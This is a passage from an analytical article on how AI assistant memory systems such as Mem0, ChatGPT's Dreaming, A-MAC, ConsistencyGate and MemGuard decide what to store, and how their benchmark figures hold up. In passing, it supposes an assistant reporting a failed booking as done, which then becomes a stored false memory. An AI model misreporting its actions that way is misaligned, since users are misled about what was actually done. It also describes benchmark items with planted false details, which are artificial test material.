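The assistant can no longer delete the user's home city by mistake, and it can still work out in December when the user was in Singapore. But it now has to make the difficult judgement when it retrieves facts rather than when it stores them. If the user flies home and never mentions it, the newest entry about their whereabouts still puts them in Singapore, and its age is the only sign that it may be out of date. Likewise, a correction such as "No, it's my sister who can't eat gluten" adds a true entry beside the false one, and the assistant has to pick the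 right one every time the subject comes up.

Since the April release, Mem0 also stores what the assistant confirms it has done "with equal weight" to what the user says. This makes sense for a message like "I've booked you a table for half past seven", because the user may later ask what time dinner is without ever having stated it. But if the booking failed and the assistant reported it anyway, Mem0 stores a false fact with the same weight as a true one. The extraction model must also distinguish a completed action, such as "I've set your receipts to go to your work address", from an offer, such as "I could send your receipts to your work address". In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, models often stored other people's claims as though the user had made them, which suggests that the extraction model will sometimes fail to make this distinction.

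Mem0's sample program for new developers shows how easily old memories can mix with new conversation. The program retrieves stored memories and adds them to the assistant's instructions. After the assistant replies, it sends the whole exchange, including those instructions, to the memory function. Unless the library filters the instructions out, the extraction model receives the old memories again, as part of what looks like a new conversation.

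Mem0 reports that the new version raised its score from 71.4 to 92.5 on LoCoMo and from 67.8 to 94.4 on LongMemEval. These are the vendor's own scores from its managed platform, which includes proprietary optimisations that the free library lacks. The company has also revised them. Mem0's *Long-term memory for AI Agents*, which accompanied an earlier release, gave the improved scores as 91.6 and 93.4.

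Dropping deletion may not explain the whole gain, because the same release also added keyword matching, links between memories that mention the same person or thing, and better handling of dates, any of which could have raised the scores. The test conditions also suit a system that accumulates entries, since Mem0 allows up to 200 retrieved memories per question and a few dozen useless ones would rarely push out the one that matters. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the score falls from 64.1 with a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 48.6 with ten million. Longer histories are harder for any system, but they probably cause problems sooner for one that never deletes memories.

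### Revising the picture between chats

OpenAI designed Dreaming, its form of background synthesis, to handle entries that become outdated before ChatGPT uses them. One of its examples is "The user is planning their birthday party for next Saturday", which is out of date once that Saturday has passed. With the older saved list, users had to correct such entries themselves, according to an OpenAI FAQ quoted by Thurrott.

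The Decoder describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts.

The system can revise the Singapore remark once other chats show that the user is home. In OpenAI's take-out example, ChatGPT then suggests restaurants near the user's home in California.

OpenAI's account leaves out how the system decides that a trip has ended. In its example of a revised memory, the original is "You're going to Singapore in July", so the date is a good indication of when the trip is over. "I'm in Singapore" has no end date. The system would have to infer one from the word "tonight", from later chats or from what it knows about where the user lives, and it could be wrong. If the user had moved to Singapore for a new job, changing the memory to "You went to Singapore" would make a true memory misleading.

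Reading many chats together gives the model evidence that no single chat contains. Someone who asks for vegetarian recipes every week for a year is probably vegetarian, or cooks for someone who is. But repetition can also mislead the model. Willison's many pelican jokes helped lead to his being described as "an avid birdwatcher", and reading more of his chats would add more of the same misleading evidence. The model also can't check its conclusions with the user, who isn't present, and once it has merged several remarks into a paragraph, it is harder to trace a sentence back to the remarks it came from.

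### What OpenAI's tests reward

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by three goals: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and constraints, and staying current. It compared the saved memories of 2024, the combination of saved memories and early dreaming from 2025, and the new system of 2026. *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, lists all nine results as success rates in per cent.

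| Goal | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry context forward | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Follow preferences | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Stay current | 9.4 | 52.2 | 75.1 |

The improvement is greatest on questions about time, where the old system scored 9.4 per cent. That system wrote each note once and never updated it, so it could hardly keep track of changes over time. The new system still fails a quarter of the questions about time and more than a quarter of those about preferences.

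All three tests score the assistant's answer. In the first, the model succeeds if it "correctly uses the relevant context", for example by recommending a flash that fits the camera the user described in an earlier chat. In the second, it succeeds if a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The third uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. A failure could mean that the system never stored the fact, that it stored the fact but didn't retrieve it, or that the model had the fact but didn't use it.

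OpenAI does not describe any of the tests as deducting marks for false or unwanted memories, but a false memory can still lower the score by spoiling an answer. The test of staying current catches outdated entries, because an old "User is in Singapore" entry leads to the wrong restaurants. A mistaken note that the user eats meat could spoil an answer about meal ideas. But a false entry that no test question touches does not affect the score, and neither does a true entry that the user would rather ChatGPT had not kept. The tests therefore reward recall, while poor precision lowers the score only when it damages an answer.

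The second test comes closest to penalizing an unwelcome memory. OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference, so an answer that mentions Stan could fail a question based on it. But that question would measure whether ChatGPT avoids mentioning Stan, and ChatGPT has to remember something about Stan to do that.

One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how an answer with an extra detail about the user can be treated as a success. ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore for a user who, according to OpenAI, enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The answer uses all three details, but it also says that the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". OpenAI presents the answer as a good example of personalisation. The user may well have mentioned this dislike and may be glad that ChatGPT remembered it, but a score for how well the itinerary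 fits can't show whether either is true.

### Training a model to manage its memory

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the memories. The model tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. It can learn a memory policy, a tendency to store some things and drop others, without anyone writing the rules.

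In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to choose among the same four operations as the original Mem0, and another to answer questions from the resulting store. The first model receives a reward when the final answer matches the reference answer, so nobody has to label individual entries as good or bad. Training on 152 questions with answers was enough. In one example, a user adopts a dog, Buddy, and later adopts another, Scout. An untrained model treats the second remark as a contradiction and deletes the entry about Buddy. The trained model updates the entry to include both dogs, because a store without Buddy leads to the wrong answer when the question is how many dogs the user has.

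The reward works well for a mistake like this, where losing a fact ruins an answer. It does much less about entries that should never have existed. Let *p* be the probability that storing a note turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *h* the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, storing the note changes the expected reward by

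Δ*R* = *p* − *h*.

Training favours storing the note whenever *p* is larger than *h*, however small both may be. The user who mentioned being adopted while asking how to tell their children might later ask a question that depends on that fact, so *p* is slightly above zero. The note is true and unlikely to spoil an answer about anything else, so *h* is close to zero, and the reward slightly favours keeping it. For a note that affects no answer at all, *p* and *h* are both zero, and training favours neither storing it nor leaving it out.

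A developer could subtract a small penalty *c* from the reward for each entry, so that storing a note raises the reward only if *p* − *h* is greater than *c*. This would reduce clutter, but the penalty would be the same for "User was born on a Tuesday" as for a false statement about the user's health. Asking questions that the conversation doesn't answer would do more to reduce false entries, since a model that invented a fact and then relied on it would lose the reward. These questions would not discourage the model from storing the adoption, because an assistant that remembers it will answer a question about it correctly and receive the same reward whether or not the user wanted it remembered.

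## Scoring and checking a memory before it is stored

Mem0's original design stores the false note "User cannot eat gluten" as long as no existing entry resembles it. A developer can add a check between extraction and storage that scores each candidate note or compares it with the conversation, and rejects notes that score too low or don't match it. Several research groups published such checks in 2026. Some of the checks mainly test whether a note will be useful, and others mainly test whether the conversation supports it. A note can easily pass one kind of test and fail the other.

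### A-MAC's weighted score

A-MAC, short for Adaptive Memory Admission Control, appeared in March 2026. It rates each candidate between 0 and 1 on five factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*U* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*N* + *w*₄*R* + *w*₅*T*.

The letters stand for utility, confidence, novelty, recency and type prior, and the weights in the examples below add up to 1. If *S* reaches a threshold, which is 0.55 in A-MAC, the system stores the candidate. The scores in this table are invented.

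| Factor | How A-MAC computes it | "User is vegetarian" | "User is at a hotel in Leeds tonight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | A language model rates how useful the note will be later | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Confidence | Word overlap between the note and the conversation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Novelty | Embeddings show how little the note resembles existing entries | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Recency | The score falls as the information ages | 1.0 | 1.0 |
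| Type prior | Rules give each kind of statement a set value | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the diet scores 0.90 and the hotel 0.64, so both pass. The hotel passes because the note is new, recent and close to what the user said, but none of that makes it useful next week. Recency does little to separate candidates at this stage, since almost everything in the current conversation is recent.

If the type prior instead has half the weight, utility has 0.2, and the other three factors have 0.1 each, the diet still scores 0.90, but the hotel falls to 0.43 and A-MAC rejects it. The developers chose the real weights by testing them on labelled candidates. When they removed the type prior, A-MAC's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.107, more than when they removed any other factor. The kind of statement was therefore the most useful thing to know about a candidate. A-MAC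 identifies it with simple rules, while the language model's estimate of utility takes up almost 98 per cent of the processing time.

If a candidate passes but conflicts with an existing entry, A-MAC merges the two. As in Mem0's original design, this can go wrong if the system mistakenly detects a conflict.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. For example, a system might extract "User is allergic to penicillin" from a user's question about whether they are. If that candidate scores zero for confidence and the same as the diet on everything else, it gets 0.74 with equal weights and 0.82 with the weights that favour type. It passes comfortably even though the system has found no support for it. *AMU* (2026), a later design that builds on the idea of judging content type and persistence, avoids this with a stricter gate. A small language model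 labels each candidate, which must pass every yes-or-no condition and also reach a minimum confidence, so usefulness can't make up for low confidence.

### Six wrong entries in ten

A-MAC's developers compared it with A-mem, a system in which a language model organises and links its own notes.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MAC | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 |
| A-mem | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 |

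A-MAC's precision is 0.417, meaning about four of every ten entries it stores are worth storing. A-mem's precision is slightly lower, by less than 0.05. In exchange for its low precision, A-MAC misses only about three of every hundred facts worth storing.

The score improved selection only slightly on the data that the developers used to set the threshold. Of every 100 candidates, 36 were worth storing, so a system that kept everything would have had a precision of 0.36. With the threshold at 0.55, A-MAC kept 83, of which 34 were worth storing and 49 were not. Of the 17 it rejected, 15 were not worth storing.

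Raising the threshold to 0.70 made the results worse. A-MAC kept 42 candidates with a precision of 0.381, and recall fell to 0.444. Even the candidates with the highest scores were therefore barely more likely to be worth storing than candidates picked at random. The score was useful for identifying some of the worst candidates but not for ranking the rest.

A-MAC's developers also describe their test data in a way that doesn't match the published benchmark. They say they used LoCoMo, which they describe as 30 conversations of 15 to 40 turns. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes conversations that average 600 turns over as many as 32 sessions. The version that most researchers now use has ten conversations, which average about 300 turns according to *Gated Memory* (Saraswat, Neelagiri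 and Manoj, 2026). Since 15 to 40 turns is a plausible length for a session, A-MAC's developers may have treated single sessions as whole conversations. If so, their test did not include the long gaps between sessions that make memory necessary.

LoCoMo's own tasks are answering questions, summarising events and continuing a dialogue. None requires labels for whether a remark was worth storing, so the labels behind the 0.417 figure must have come from somewhere else, and a different labeller might have labelled some remarks differently.

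A-MAC's results by topic don't fit its overall result either. Its F1 was 0.482 on personal conversations and 0.338 on professional ones, but its reported overall F1 was 0.583. If those two groups made up the whole test set, the overall F1 would have to fall between their scores. Unless a large part of the test set belongs to neither group, these figures can't all come from the same set of decisions. The comparison with A-mem may still be valid because both systems were given the same test, but the precision figure is weak evidence of how A-MAC would perform for real users.

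### Word overlap as a measure of confidence

A-MAC's confidence factor is meant to show whether the conversation supports a note. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers developed for grading automatic summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. If that series has *L* words and the two texts have *a* and *b* words, the usual score is

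2*L* / (*a* + *b*).

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. The scores below come from applying this formula to short remarks, ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting "I'm" and "can't" as one word each.

| What the user typed | Candidate memory | Does the remark support it? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't eat meat" | "User is vegetarian" | Mostly, though the user may eat fish | 0.00 |
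| "I'm vegetarian" | "User is vegetarian" | Yes | 0.40 |
| "Is my shoe broken?" | "The shoe is broken" | No | 0.50 |
| "She can't eat gluten" | "User cannot eat gluten" | No, wrong person | 0.50 |
| "Am I allergic to penicillin?" | "User is allergic to penicillin" | No | 0.60 |

All three unsupported notes score higher than both of the reasonable ones. Tao and colleagues' shoe rule would reject the third candidate, but it scores well on word overlap because a question usually contains most of the words of the statement it asks about. A good note may also score low because it paraphrases the user. These five examples were chosen to expose the problem, so they can't show how often it occurs. They do show that ROUGE-L measures similarity of wording, and that a user can assert something, ask about it or say it of someone else in very similar words.

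A single wrong detail is just as hard for A-MAC to catch. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a note that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation says 2012. The false note is as relevant, new and recent as the true one. If the user typed "Alice graduated in 2012", the false note would also have an overlap of 0.75 with that sentence.

Saraswat and colleagues have a language model judge the full exchange before their system, Gated Memory, extracts any facts. In one of their examples, a user drove an SUV last weekend because it was the only rental available. Once this has been reduced to "User drives an SUV", checking the note alone can't reveal that the car was rented. Gated Memory also labels each fact as directly stated or inferred, and it may not introduce a person or thing that the conversation doesn't mention.

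The benefit was small in Saraswat and colleagues' test. Gated Memory let through 94 per cent of the remarks in LoCoMo, and the share of questions answered correctly rose from 50.6 to 51.9 per cent. The share fell from 50.0 to 47.9 per cent on questions that require several facts. Saraswat and colleagues attribute this drop to judging each fact separately, since a remark that seems useless alone may link two others. Like Chhikara and colleagues, they left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, which are the best test for false memories.

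### Asking several times

ConsistencyGate, which Zhang and Li published in July 2026, tries to measure support directly. The system gives a language model a candidate memory and some source text, and asks how strongly the text supports the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks *K* times and averages the answers:

*p̂* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *K*.

A candidate memory is stored if its average score reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend scoring it five times and using a threshold of 0.7. For "User is vegetarian", a model given the remark "I don't eat meat" might produce scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.8, so the memory is stored even though it shares no words with the remark. For "The shoe is broken", a model that accounts for the question mark in the user's message should give low scores each time.

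Zhang and Li tested the gate on sets with equal numbers of true and false facts, so half of what a system stored would be false if it stored everything. On a synthetic set generated from five short texts, the gate accepted every true fact, and only 1.2 per cent of what it stored was false. They treat this result as an upper bound on performance, because the texts were unambiguous and some of the false facts contained an obvious contradiction.

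Results on longer conversations were much weaker. For LoCoMo, Zhang and Li took 50 true facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail, such as saying that a woman had moved from Germany instead of Sweden. With Qwen2.5-32B, their main model, the gate had a recall of 0.58 and 34.1 per cent of the facts it stored were false, which works out at 29 of the 50 true facts and 15 of the 50 false ones. On a second set of conversations, it stored 38 of 41 true facts and 22 of 41 false ones. With a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gate did better on LoCoMo, storing 34 true facts and 8 false ones.

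The gate rejected 42 per cent of the true facts from LoCoMo because the prompt required explicit support, and people had often only implied the facts or spread them over several messages. An assistant with this gate would miss a lot of what users tell it indirectly. For example, someone might mention the nursery run, a school uniform and a parents' evening without saying "I have children".

The test also gave the gate an unusual advantage because Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts into memory. When someone in the conversation said she had moved from Germany, the gate could find the entry about Sweden. In ordinary use, the first mention of a fact has no correct entry to be compared with. The test also mostly measured whether the gate could detect claims that contradicted stored facts. True updates contradict stored facts too, as when a user moves from Cardiff to Leeds, but the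 test included no such changes, so it doesn't show whether the gate would accept them.

### Errors the model makes every time

Asking repeatedly helps if a model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model answers only yes or no, that its answers are independent, and that a false note passes a threshold of 0.7 if at least four of five answers are yes. If the model wrongly answers yes half the time, asking five times instead of once reduces the note's chance of passing from 50 to 19 per cent. If it wrongly answers yes nine times out of ten, the chance rises from 90 to 92 per cent. If it answers yes every time, the note always passes. More answers give a better estimate of the model's usual answer, but that answer may be wrong.

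Zhang and Li's results suggest that most of the gate's errors recur when the model is asked the same question again. On their synthetic data, asking ten times instead of once raised Qwen's precision from 0.931 to 0.944 and changed the other three models' precision by half a percentage point or less. Changing the threshold had a larger effect. For Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the four, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increased precision from 0.860 to 0.997. Zhang and Li did not report the same comparison of asking one, five and ten times for real conversations, where answers may vary more.

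Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat when answering general-knowledge and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 further attempts. Self-consistent errors did not become much rarer as models got larger, although other errors did. A method that relied on disagreement between answers was no better than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse.

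Newer models can also be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, rewording each question, reordering its options or changing it in other ways. When a model was wrong, its answers were highly consistent in 60 per cent of cases, and in more than three-quarters of those it gave the same wrong answer every time. Keeping only the consistent answers still cut the error rate by about a third.

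Letting a model reason before it answers may make agreement between its answers less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with and without a reasoning step on five benchmarks. Reasoning made the models more accurate, but in all ten comparisons it also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 per cent for the smaller model.

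These studies asked models for facts or calculations. A memory gate should have an easier task because it is given the relevant text. However, in Zhang and Li's experiments the same model extracted the facts and checked them. If a model takes "Another 6 a.m. meeting, my favourite" literally when it writes the note, it will probably do so again when it checks the note, however many times the system repeats the check.

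A different model might read the remark correctly. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 per cent of one model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a larger model from another developer, and that adding evidence from a second model improved detection. Zhang and colleagues found more overlap between the two newer models. Both were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, when about 45 would be expected by chance. A second model from another company is therefore worth using, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

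### Asking a different question

Changing the question the system asks may help more than repeating it. *AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) studies plans that a system records as facts. For example, a user says they might move to Seattle, and the system records Seattle as their home. When the user later asks for somewhere "near where I live", the assistant searches the wrong city.

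Sharma and colleagues tested three questions on 163 statements from LongMemEval, measuring how well the answers separated statements that should update the user's profile from those that shouldn't. They used AUROC, on which 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Asking whether a fact should be stored scored 0.62, and asking whether it was true now scored 0.69. Asking the model to classify the statement as speculation, a completed event, a correction or something else scored 0.93, though that score may be inflated because the researchers developed the categories on the same collection of conversations. Still, the model can classify a statement from the text without predicting what will be useful.

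AgentMemGate keeps a user's speculative plans out of the store until the user confirms or drops them. When an extractor recorded statements literally and had no gate, it stored 35 of 40 unfulfilled plans as current facts while their outcome was still open. With the gate, it stored none. On a harder set of conversations, the gate reduced the share of such plans still in the store at the end from 23.9 to 3.4 per cent. Language models wrote all of these conversations, so the figures don't show how often real users' plans cause this error.

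A gate that holds plans back until the user confirms them can miss indirect confirmations. A user who planned to join a gym may never say "I joined" but may complain about the showers there. In 20 conversations with such casual confirmations, the system with the gate answered 13 questions correctly, compared with 19 for the system without it. The ungated system did well because it had stored each plan as a fact from the start, and all the plans in these conversations came true.

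The gate can also act only on candidates that AgentMemGate has matched to a field in the user's profile, such as home city or employer, and many tentative remarks match none. In one case, the system turned a remark about perhaps trying a new bag into a "conditional bag interest" but failed to match it to the field for the user's work bag. It therefore never held the plan for later confirmation, and had no pending entry to promote if the user bought the bag.

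### Sorting memories by type

MemGuard, introduced in May 2026 (Ha, Kim and colleagues, *MEMGUARD*), tries to prevent errors caused by mixing different kinds of memory. In the paper's example, a user's friend takes ibuprofen for a headache and feels better. A system that mixes them might turn this into the general claim that ibuprofen is effective for headaches, and lose a warning that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma.

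MemGuard splits the conversation into pieces of information and labels each one as semantic (a fact), episodic (an event) or procedural (a way of doing something). A second pass checks for information the first one missed. The system then compares each piece with up to 20 similar entries of the same type and adds it, uses it to update an entry, or skips it. An event therefore can't overwrite a lasting fact, but MemGuard records links between the two so the assistant can retrieve them together.

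The second pass looks only for missing facts and does not check whether the existing notes are true. If the first pass wrongly produced "User cannot eat gluten", the second pass gives the system no reason to remove it. Sorting notes by type wouldn't catch the error either, because the false note still qualifies as a semantic memory.

Despite this, MemGuard scored well on HaluMem, a benchmark for false memories. It was 89.53 per cent accurate at avoiding unsupported memories during extraction, compared with 61.86 per cent for the best rival. But the rivals' results came from an earlier study that used GPT-4o to both run and score the systems, while Ha and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to run MemGuard and GPT-4.1 to score it. When they repeated the test with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, MemGuard scored 74.53 per cent, which reduced its lead from nearly 28 points to nearly 13.

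In other experiments with MemGuard, storing each type of memory separately reduced accuracy on a benchmark of questions about personal memories from 76.30 to 69.71 per cent, because related information ended up in different places. Accuracy rose to 79.44 per cent only when the system also chose which types to search and followed the links between entries. Removing the second pass from the full system reduced accuracy by 1.7 points. MemGuard also takes about 18 seconds to write ten entries, compared with a fifth of a second for MemOS, a competing system. An assistant that uses background synthesis could accommodate that delay more easily than one that saves notes while the user waits.

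### Trying a memory out

A user may not want the assistant to bring up a note even if it is well supported, lasting and correctly sorted. *ConMem* (2026) describes a check that comes closer to testing for this. Before storing a memory, the system tries it on several invented questions and scores its effect on the answers. On a relevant question, a helpful use of the memory adds 1. On an irrelevant question, bringing it up unnecessarily subtracts 0.5. On a question designed to expose risks, a harmful use subtracts 1.5. The system stores the memory if the total is clearly positive, rejects it if the total is clearly negative, and treats totals near zero as inconclusive.

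For the user who mentioned being adopted while asking how to tell their children, the memory might earn 1 point on a question about illnesses that run in families. It would lose 0.5 points if the assistant also mentioned the adoption while suggesting a birthday present, and another 1.5 if the assistant revealed it in a letter that the children would read. The total would be −1, so the system would reject the memory. If the assistant handled the last two questions tactfully, the memory would lose no points and the system would store it. The score depends on which questions the system tries and how the assistant answers them, and no one consults the user.

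## How often systems store the wrong thing or miss the right one

Most of what people type to an assistant isn't worth remembering, so high precision is hard to reach even for a system that classifies most remarks correctly.

Suppose a user makes 200 remarks, and 10 of them are worth keeping. The system stores 9 of those 10, but it also stores 5 per cent of the other 190, which is 9 or 10 remarks. It has judged about 95 per cent of the remarks correctly, yet about half of the remarks it stores are not worth keeping.

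In general, let π be the share of remarks worth keeping, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of the other remarks that the system wrongly keeps. Then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Precision in the example is 0.49. If 100 of the 200 remarks had been worth keeping, the same system would have stored 90 right entries and 5 wrong ones, raising precision to 0.95. With only 10 worth keeping, it could wrongly store at most one of the other 190 and still reach 0.90.

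A test with an unusually high share of good candidates therefore makes a system look better than it is. Half the facts in Zhang and Li's tests of ConsistencyGate were true, and 36 per cent of A-MAC's candidates were worth storing. Everyday chat probably has a smaller share, since ChatGPT saved only about one entry for every eleven exchanges in the histories that Dash and colleagues studied.

### When a note is worth the risk

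Precision treats all wrong entries alike, but a mistaken note about someone's taste in food usually does less harm than one about their health. Let *p* be the probability that a note is right, *B* the benefit of storing it if it is right, and *C* the cost of storing it if it is wrong. If leaving the note out has a value of zero, the expected value of storing it is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive when

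*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* and *C* both equal 1 for a food preference, the threshold is 0.5, so the system should store the note if it is more likely to be right than wrong. For a guess about the user's health, *C* might be 9 while *B* is still 1, since a wrong guess could lead to unsuitable advice. This raises the threshold to 0.9. If the system is 80 per cent sure of each note, the expected value of storing it is 0.6 for the food preference and −1 for the health guess.

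The same threshold applies to a whole store of similar notes, with precision replacing *p*. A store of 9 right food preferences and 9.5 wrong ones (the average in the example above) has a value of 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, so the user would be slightly better off without it. If the notes were health guesses, the value would be 9 − 85.5 = −76.5.

The earlier example "User was born on a Tuesday" has almost no benefit, so its threshold under this formula is close to 1. Storing a true note that the user didn't want does some harm, *D*, which reduces the note's benefit to *B* − *D*. For the earlier remark about being adopted, *D* may well be larger than *B*, in which case no degree of certainty would justify storing it.

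These values are invented, and a developer would have to estimate real ones. The system would also need a reliable estimate of *p*, which is hard to get from a model that makes the same mistake every time.

### What HaluMem measures

The *HaluMem* benchmark tests the memories a system stores as well as the answers it gives from them. Chen, Niu and colleagues (November 2025, revised January 2026) invented 20 users, each with a profile, a career and some changing preferences. They turned these lives into a series of events, wrote down the memories a system should take from each event, and then had a language model generate the conversations. The benchmark has about 15,000 reference memories and 30,000 exchanges.

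They also planted 2,648 false details. In each case, the assistant mentions something that resembles a real fact about the user, and the user neither confirms nor denies it. For example, the assistant might refer to a user's love of jazz when the user has only mentioned the blues. A good system should not store these details.

The benchmark has two versions. The medium set has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The long set pads the same conversations to about a million tokens with unrelated questions on general knowledge and mathematics. In this table, recall is the share of reference memories that the system extracted. All figures except the entry counts are percentages.

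| System | Set | Recall | Accuracy | Entries | Planted details resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Medium | 42.9 | 60.9 | 16,291 | 56.8 |
| Mem0 | Long | 3.2 | 46.0 | 2,433 | 87.7 |
| Memobase | Medium | 14.6 | 32.3 | 17,081 | 80.8 |
| Memobase | Long | 6.2 | 25.6 | 11,795 | 85.4 |
| Supermemory | Medium | 41.5 | 60.8 | 22,551 | 51.8 |
| Supermemory | Long | 53.0 | 29.7 | 77,134 | 36.9 |
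| MemOS | Medium | 74.1 | 59.6 | 71,793 | 44.9 |
| MemOS | Long | 81.9 | 43.8 | 99,462 | 28.9 |

On the medium set, Mem0 missed more than half of the reference memories. MemOS missed about a quarter, but it wrote almost five entries for every reference memory and stored 55 per cent of the planted details.

The padding in the long set contains no information about the users, so ideally it would make no difference. With it, Mem0 wrote 85 per cent fewer entries and its recall fell sharply. MemOS wrote nearly 28,000 more entries and its recall rose, but about nine in ten of the additional entries concerned something that no reference memory covers. Chen and colleagues conclude that memory systems need to handle irrelevant information better.

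The resistance figures mean little without recall figures, because a system that stored nothing would resist every planted detail. Mem0 resisted 87.7 per cent of the planted details on the long set mainly because it stored so little.

Accuracy in HaluMem also differs from precision because it doesn't depend on whether an entry was worth storing. GPT-4o checks each entry against the conversation and the reference memories. It gives full marks if they support the whole entry, part marks if they support some of it, and no marks if they support none of it. "User asked how volcanoes form" would get full marks if the user had asked that, even if the note was useless. Precision could therefore be well below the 60 per cent or so that most systems scored for accuracy on the medium set.

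### Surplus entries and the F1 score

Chen and colleagues also report an F1 score, but they calculate its precision only over entries that match a reference memory. An entry matches if it concerns the same kinds of fact as the references, such as the user's job or home city, even if it gets the details wrong. A system could therefore add 50,000 notes about other kinds of fact and keep the same F1.

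MemOS's F1 improved from 79.7 on the medium set to 82.1 on the long set, even though its accuracy fell by 16 points and the number of its entries that match no reference rose from about 26,600 to 51,200. If the F1 formula used accuracy over all entries, the score would fall from 66.0 to 57.1.

In the published figures for the medium set, MemOS scored 86 per cent for accuracy on entries that matched a reference and 60 per cent overall, so the surplus entries, which matched none, must have averaged about 14 per cent. This is surprisingly low for notes drawn from a conversation. Either MemOS invented a great deal, or GPT-4o marked down true notes because no reference mentioned them.

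Recall is scored leniently in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tell GPT-4o not to lower the score for extra entries and, if two entries conflict, to give credit for the better one. A store that held both "User likes parrots" and "User dislikes parrots" could get full marks for recalling that the user likes parrots.

Several of the researchers who wrote HaluMem work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, and some also co-wrote the MemOS paper. This connection matters because the F1 score favours systems that extract a lot, as MemOS does. However, Chen and colleagues report that MemOS was among the worst at resisting planted details, and they have published their data and code. Their results for Mem0 are out of date because they tested it before its April 2026 redesign.

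### Later results on HaluMem

Newer systems have much higher recall, but they don't all do better at leaving things out.

*MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small model, also from MemTensor, that decides whether a remark is worth remembering before it writes anything. It can store the remark, hold it until the user says more, search older memories to work out what the user means, or ignore it. During training, the heaviest penalty was for storing something it should not have. On the medium set, its recall was 96.6 per cent and its F1 was 98.2, but it resisted only 19.2 per cent of the false details that the assistant had introduced, storing about four in five of them. The results table in *MemReader* marks lower resistance as better, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' definition, so a reader could easily mistake this failure for a success.

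*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes MOSAIC, which had a better balance on the medium set. MOSAIC checks each new fact for conflicts with related entries. It also gives each fact a confidence score, based partly on whether the user stated it directly, and asks a follow-up question if the score is below 0.6. The table compares these systems with MemOS and MemGuard, Ha and colleagues' system for sorting memories by type. The last column gives the share of HaluMem's questions that each system answered correctly.

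| System | Recall | Accuracy | Planted details resisted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| MemReader (4B) | 96.6 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 57.0 |
| MemGuard | 90.5 | 89.5 | Not reported | 59.5 |
| MOSAIC | 83.9 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 73.1 |

MOSAIC wrote half as many entries as MemOS, recalled more of the reference memories and left out far more of the planted details. MOSAIC used a 2026 Qwen model, while the MemOS result came from the original study, so the newer model may explain part of the improvement.

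MOSAIC's advantage largely disappears on the long set, where its accuracy was 37.3 per cent and it resisted 35.6 per cent of planted details. These figures are also hard to reconcile with its reported recall of 90.7 per cent, which would mean that it captured about 13,500 reference memories with 10,819 entries, only 4,163 of which matched a reference. Many entries may have combined several facts, or the long test may not have covered all the conversations.

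The table also shows that better extraction doesn't guarantee better answers. MemReader captured nearly all the reference memories but answered fewer questions correctly than MemOS. Kang and colleagues suggest that retrieval and the model that writes the answers also matter. Their answering model differed from the one in the original study.

Some papers use the same name for different measures, so comparing their results requires care. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Memobase's "Memory Accuracy" as 92.24 per cent. This is its precision on the entries that match a reference, whereas its accuracy over all entries was 32.29 per cent. *NLPG* (2026) repeats the 92.24 per cent figure under the same label. Someone who read only these papers might think Memobase rarely stores anything false.

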